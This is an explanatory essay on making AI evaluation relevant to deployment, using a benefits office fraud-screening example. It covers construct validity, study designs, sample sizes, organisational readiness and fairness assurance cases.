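*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes that an organisation do this work with the people concerned before anyone picks a metric. The result is a *Context Brief*, which links each concern to a defined concept and to things an evaluator could observe. It distinguishes between what the evaluator can learn from the model's outputs and what she has to observe in use.

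In their example, a publicly owned rail operator wants software that ranks job applicants. One concern, which the brief lists under accountability, is whether the tool shifts liability to front-line workers. The brief also describes how the software might affect hiring. For instance, hurried recruiters may look mainly at the applicants at the top of the list, and testing the ranking alone would not reveal this.

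In the benefits office, tenants might ask whether the money will arrive before the rent is due. The concept is timeliness, the indicator is the share of qualified applicants whose first payment comes too late, and the city can measure it only once the system is in use. Holmes and colleagues give the rail operator as an illustration and don't report any evaluation that a brief improved. Still, writing a brief takes little work compared with running a study that measures the wrong thing.

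### Do equal false positive rates measure fairness?

*Construct validity* is how well a measure captures the concept it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) divide it into seven kinds in *Measurement and Fairness*. Suppose the city reports, as evidence that the office is fair, that its model has the same false positive rate for applicants born in the country and those born abroad. Each kind of validity raises a different question about that claim.

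| Kind of validity | Question | A finding that would cause doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the figures look plausible? | A group of 2,000 people has no false positives at all |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | It leaves out refusals, delays and appeals |
| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same thing? | An ombudsman who rereads random files finds a gap |
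| Discriminant | Does it vary with things it should not reflect? | The rates rise and fall with the investigators' workload |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that are not part of it? | Groups with more wrong flags do not wait longer for their money |
| Hypothesis | Does it support well-founded beliefs about the concept? | Correcting a known fault in how the model reads foreign payslips does not change the rates |
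| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | The provider equalises the rates by wrongly flagging more people in the better-off group |

The content question causes the most trouble. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants in American courts will reoffend. Journalists called it unfair because it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Northpointe, its developer, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Green describes this conflict as separation against sufficiency. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the two sides disagreed about what fairness is, not how to measure it, and that the mathematics hid this choice between values from the people it affected most.

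They are right about that dispute, but people who agree on a definition can still measure it badly. COMPAS counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending, so it misses crimes that lead to no arrest and includes false arrests. The benefits office has a similar problem if its investigators make mistakes. Suppose the model wrongly flags 52 of 900 qualified applicants in group A (5.8%) and 90 of 900 in group B (10%). The investigators clear everyone in A but wrongly confirm 40 of the flags in B. The office's records then show 50 false positives among 860 qualified applicants in B, a rate of 5.8%. The measured disparity is zero only because the investigators made mistakes about group B.

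A measure also needs *reliability*, giving similar results when nothing relevant has changed. According to a Human Rights Watch investigation that Jacobs and Wallach describe, the software for the British benefit Universal Credit measured income unreliably. It totalled a claimant's wages over a month that began when she applied. If her employer paid her £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April, both payments could fall in the same month, and the software would then treat her as earning £2,000 a month. Jacobs and Wallach suggest that the developers might have noticed the fault by checking whether a claimant's measured income depended on her start date.

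Validity is a matter of degree. If the office's records are sound, equal false positive rates are good evidence that the model exposes qualified people in both groups to the same risk of a wrong flag, but weak evidence that the office is fair, because most of what the office does to people happens after the flag.

### What researchers measure

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that construct validity still gets little attention in AI evaluation. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures from 257 papers that claimed to assess whether AI follows ethical principles, and recorded which part or parts of the system each measure assesses.

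| Part assessed | Share of the 791 measures |
|---|---|
| Model | 57.3% |
| Output | 42.6% |
| Interaction between users and output | 25.4% |
| Data or input | 16.2% |

Among the fairness measures, 87.5% assess the model or its output. Few measures assess a full system, and most of those concern its environmental impact, such as total energy use. That may be because energy is easy to add up across parts, whereas fairness and control depend on how the parts interact. Only 26.9% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. Rismani and colleagues also found no case of anyone tracing a measurement of one component to harm that users experienced.

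The review is good evidence that computing researchers have mostly invented measures for parts of deployments, and have assumed that these measures are connected to people's experience. It does not show that the measures are unrelated to harm. It covered computing research, so it would miss most trials in economics or medicine, such as the one by Grimon and Mills. It also stopped collecting papers in February 2024, and a count of published measures gives little evidence of which ones organisations use.

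*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) sorts evaluations into three layers by how much context they include. *Capability* evaluations test the AI system and its technical components, *human interaction* evaluations study people using it, and *systemic impact* evaluations look at its effects on society. With misinformation, for example, an evaluator can test how often a chatbot makes false statements, then whether its users believe them, and whether public trust in shared media declines. Weidinger and colleagues described capability evaluation as the main approach to safety evaluation at the time. The layers overlap, and evaluators can work on all three at once. For the benefits office, the layers are roughly the accuracy of the flags, what caseworkers do with them, and whether the benefit reaches the people entitled to it.

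### A pilot that tested at three levels

The American standards agency NIST has tried combining several kinds of test in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. In *model testing*, evaluators ran scripted prompts. In *red teaming*, people tried to make an application break its rules. In *field testing*, people used an application for an ordinary purpose, such as planning a meal.

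NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications. A higher score means a greater risk that the application is not valid and reliable, and each application's overall score is the highest of its scores at the three levels.

| Risk score out of 10 | Travel planner | TV guide that avoids spoilers | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
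| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The columns can't be compared with each other because each covers a different application and task. Within each column, however, the model test and the field test gave different results. The model test gave the lowest risk for the travel planner and the TV guide but the highest for the meal planner, so one can't correct for the difference by assuming that model tests are always too lenient or always too strict.

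*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) suggests three explanations for the meal planner's results. Its users may have missed problems that expert annotators noticed, the planner may struggle with single scripted prompts, or the prompts may not have resembled real use. One of the eight prompts asked for hamburgers and hot dogs, as raw as possible. The published scores allow a check on the first explanation, because annotators answered the same five questions about model tests and field tests. Their answers averaged 6.30 for the model test and about 2.84 for the field test. Users missing problems can't explain that gap, because it doesn't depend on users' opinions.

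Annotators answered "unable to determine" in 111 of 741 first-round judgements on whether an application had broken its rules. There were only 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. Greenberg and colleagues say that because the scores do not yet account for measurement error, they should not be used to rank models. The scores also depend on how the three levels are combined. The meal planner's overall score would have been 4.16 if NIST had averaged the levels instead of taking the highest.

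NIST hopes larger field tests will show how often interactions help or harm people, and which people. The pilot's field tests covered human interaction, but the testers carried out assigned tasks for themselves, without a manager, a quota or an applicant waiting for a decision.

### What each kind of study can establish

*Reality Check* (2025) describes field testing as observing people as they use AI over several sessions under partly controlled conditions, so that the evaluator studies the people and the technology together. Other designs use conditions that are closer to those of a working office, or further from them.

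| Design | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model test on past applications | The model's error rates on those applications | How staff and new applicants will behave |
| User study, in which caseworkers judge files with known answers | Whether they notice wrong flags and understand the screen | Whether they do so under a real workload |
| Shadow running, in which the model scores live applications but nobody sees the scores | How many current applicants it would flag, and technical faults | How the flags would change decisions |
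| Staged pilot, in which a few teams start first | Practical problems, and whether staff use the tool | Whether differences come from the tool or from the teams |
| Randomised access to the tool | The average effect of access on what happens to people | Why it happens, and effects on the whole office |
| Before-and-after comparison | Whether outcomes changed | What else changed at the same time |
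| Monitoring and complaints | Sudden faults and harms nobody foresaw | How common a harm is among people who do not complain |

A user study works well for measuring an applicant's understanding of a letter or an overseer's hit rate, because the researcher knows the right answers. Shadow running is best for finding a wrong cut-off before it affects anyone. Amsterdam might have learned this way that Smart Check would lead to more investigations than its caseworkers did.

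Randomised access is the best of these designs for finding out whether a tool changes outcomes. If chance decides which applications come with a flag, the two sets of applicants will be alike on average in every other respect. A staged pilot can offer some of the same advantage if the city chooses at random which teams start first.

But randomising individual applications can't reveal an effect that reaches everybody. If news of the fraud model deters people from applying, it does so before the office assigns anyone to either half of the trial. Caseworkers may also learn from the flags and judge unflagged applications differently, which makes the two halves more alike. A city could avoid the second problem by randomising caseworkers instead of applications, and reduce the first by randomising whole districts, but either option requires many more people.

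### People whose true status nobody knows

An office usually knows who really qualified only among the people it investigated, and it did not choose those people at random.

Suppose the model flags 200 of 1,000 applicants. Caseworkers investigate only those 200 and find that 60 do not qualify. The office's records are then consistent with a false negative rate anywhere from 0%, if all 800 unflagged applicants qualify, to 93% (800 out of 860), if none do. More investigations of flagged applicants would not narrow this range.

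Suppose the office investigates a random 100 of the 800 and finds 5 who do not qualify. That suggests about 40 of the 800 do not qualify.

| | Without the random sample | Best estimate with it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 0% to 93% | 40% | About 18% to 60% |
| False positive rate | 15% to 100% | 15.6% | About 15% to 16.5% |

The same 100 investigations give an almost exact estimate of the false positive rate but a very uncertain estimate of the false negative rate. Nearly all the qualified applicants are in the large unflagged group, so finding a few more or fewer unqualified people there hardly changes the number of qualified applicants. But the number of unqualified applicants depends heavily on how many the model missed. Comparing false negative rates between groups therefore requires a much larger random sample than comparing false positive rates.

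Random investigations also burden people who are not suspected of anything. The office can reduce this burden by checking records it already holds and by continuing to pay the benefit while it investigates. Another option is to measure an outcome that is recorded for everyone. The Colorado trial used hospital visits, so researchers could follow children who had not been investigated.

The measure still has to suit the purpose. Jacobs and Wallach describe American health software that picked patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs, which insurers record for everyone they cover. Black patients had incurred lower costs than white patients with similar needs because they had less access to care, so even complete cost records understated their needs. Only 18% of the patients that one such model picked were Black.

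### How many people a study needs

Suppose the office wrongly refuses 10% of qualified applicants in group A and 12% in group B. The number of people a study needs from each group to detect this difference is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 comes from using a two-sided 5% test, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference. The 0.84 gives the study 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The result is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1056) / 0.0004, or about 3,800 people per group.

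| Wrongful refusals in A and B | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | 14,700 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,800 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of people a study needs. All of them must be qualified applicants whose status someone has checked. If each check takes an hour, the study of 10% against 12% needs about 7,700 hours, or more than four years of one person's work.

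Small groups make this harder. If only 5% of qualified applicants belong to B, the office would have to receive about 77,000 qualified applications to find 3,800 from that group. Taking a much larger sample from A would reduce the number needed from B, but only to about 2,100.

To find out whether a tool *changes* the gap, a study has to compare each group with and without the tool, which makes four sets of people. If the tool lowers the rate in B from 12% to 10% and leaves A at 10%, the study needs about 7,400 people in each set, or nearly 30,000 in total. The Colorado trial, with 170 Black children, was far too small for this.

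Randomising caseworkers increases the number of applicants needed again, because each caseworker's files tend to have similar results. Statisticians multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of files per caseworker and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results for one caseworker's files. With 100 files per caseworker and a correlation of only 0.02, comparing the office with and without the tool requires about three times as many applicants.

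A small office can't run such a study alone, but it can pool data with other offices that use the same software, or look only for large differences. In either case, "we found no significant disparity" means little unless the office also reports the smallest disparity its study could have detected.

### Whether the organisation is ready

Some projects never get far enough for a field study. Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, describe two AI tools in a large public education system that worked well enough technically but could not move to wider use. One estimates children's body measurements from photographs to help identify those who may need a referral. The team collected initial data and began developing the model within two months, but extending data collection to other schools took over six more months because the team had to negotiate access at each site.

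The other tool analyses recordings of children reading aloud for signs of learning difficulties. Before wider use, internal reviewers wanted limits on who could see a child's risk score, protection against stigmatising labels, and a formal way to refer children for help. None of these would have made the model more accurate, but even an accurate score does not help a child unless it leads to a referral.

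Legara and colleagues propose assessing an organisation on five dimensions before it deploys a particular system:

- whether approvals, workflows and training are in place;
- whether it can obtain representative data;
- whether it has qualified people to review the outputs and act on them;
- whether it can pay for maintenance after the pilot;
- whether it has the legal basis, consent and complaint procedures it needs.

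The answers lead to a decision such as no deployment, a limited pilot or wider use. The researchers don't offer a validated score or fixed thresholds. They claim that each dimension is independently necessary, but two stalled projects can't establish this, since successful projects might have had similar gaps. The list is more useful as a set of questions. For example, the benefits office doesn't have to wait for a field study to find out whether anyone is free to phone applicants about wrong flags.

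### When the model changes before the study ends

The most practical objection to measuring a whole deployment is that it takes too long. The models in the medical chatbot trial by Bean and colleagues were already old when the results appeared, and the Colorado researchers were still correcting their analysis four years after their trial ended. By the time a field study ends, the provider may have replaced the model several times. The result may also not hold in another city with different staff and tenants. A model test takes hours and can be repeated after every update, so an organisation with limited money could reasonably prefer it.

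One reply is to retest only what has changed. Suppose a new version of the model flags 3% of qualified applicants differently. If caseworkers respond to each flag as before, and nothing else on their screens has changed, the rate of wrongful refusals can move by at most 3 percentage points, since nothing changes for the other 97%. The office can then concentrate on the files where the flags differ, which might number about 1,500 in an office with 50,000 applications a year.

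Caseworkers may respond differently than before, though, and may miss new errors in cases where they had learned to rely on the model. After each major update, the office therefore also needs a short user study or a few weeks of close observation.

Continuous monitoring catches some of what retesting misses. If the office rechecks 200 qualified applicants a month and normally refuses 10% of them wrongly, it will find about 20 wrongful refusals. A fault that doubles the rate will produce about 40 and will probably attract attention in the first month. But a rise from 10% to 12% means only four more cases, which is less than the usual variation from month to month, so small disparities take longer to detect.

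The deployer also has some control over how quickly the system changes. A city can require its provider to keep one version in place for a year, apart from urgent repairs, while it measures the results. Some findings will also hold whichever version is in use, for example that tenants misread the refusal letter or that people in group B rarely appeal.

It is harder to know whether one city's results will hold in another. Wallach and colleagues insist that evaluators re-examine a measure's validity in each new context, and the same caution applies to the results of a trial. The second city can still use the first city's study to decide what to check. If the tool's benefit depended on caseworkers having time to phone applicants, the second city can find out within a day whether its own caseworkers have that time.

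### Joining partial evidence in an assurance case

This evidence comes from different methods and goes out of date at different speeds. An *assurance case* combines it into one argument that a system has a stated property, as the safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro did for safety. In *Fair by design*, Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024) apply the method to fairness. Their example is software that helps doctors predict which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. They want developers to build the argument throughout a system's life, instead of checking fairness once just before deployment.

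An assurance case starts with a claim specific enough to be proved false. The benefits office might claim that, until 31 March, qualified applicants born abroad will be at most 2 percentage points more likely than other qualified applicants to lack the benefit on rent day because of an uncorrected mistake. The office then divides this claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would reopen it |
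|---|---|---|
| The online form turns away similar shares of qualified people in both groups | Counts of rejected forms, and calls to a random sample of those people | A new form or document requirement |
| The model wrongly flags similar shares | Model test, shadow running, and random checks of unflagged files | A new version or cut-off |
| Caseworkers wrongly refuse similar shares, with or without a flag | Log of flags and decisions, and a second look at sampled refusals | A new screen, a heavier workload or a new rule on overrides |
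| The office corrects similar shares of wrongful refusals before rent day | Appeal dates, and a sample of refusals that nobody challenged | A new letter, deadline or appeal procedure |

The last column answers the objection about speed. A new model version means reassessing the second row and, if staff respond to it differently, the third. The evidence on forms and appeals is still usable.

The four supporting claims do not prove the main one. Four small gaps in the same direction can add up to more than 2 percentage points, and stages that show no gap on their own can produce one when combined, as the two screening stages showed. The office therefore also has to check the main claim directly by following a random sample of applicants from the form to the payment. If the sample shows a gap that the rows don't explain, the office has overlooked an interaction between them.

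An organisation that writes an assurance case usually wants it to succeed, which is a reason to involve outsiders. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) provides interview questions, a rubric and a report template for outside assessors, who examine how an organisation built and runs a system and what results the system produces. Kim and colleagues tried the method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. The early results suggest the method is usable and identifies problems specific to each system. They do not claim to have shown that better processes cause better outcomes, because showing this would take longer studies in several fields.

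An outside assessor can also insist that the office leave a row empty when it lacks adequate evidence. If only 300 qualified applicants a year belong to some group, the office may never be able to rule out a 2-point gap for them. It could still review every refusal in that group by hand, which would take far less work than a study large enough to rule out the gap.
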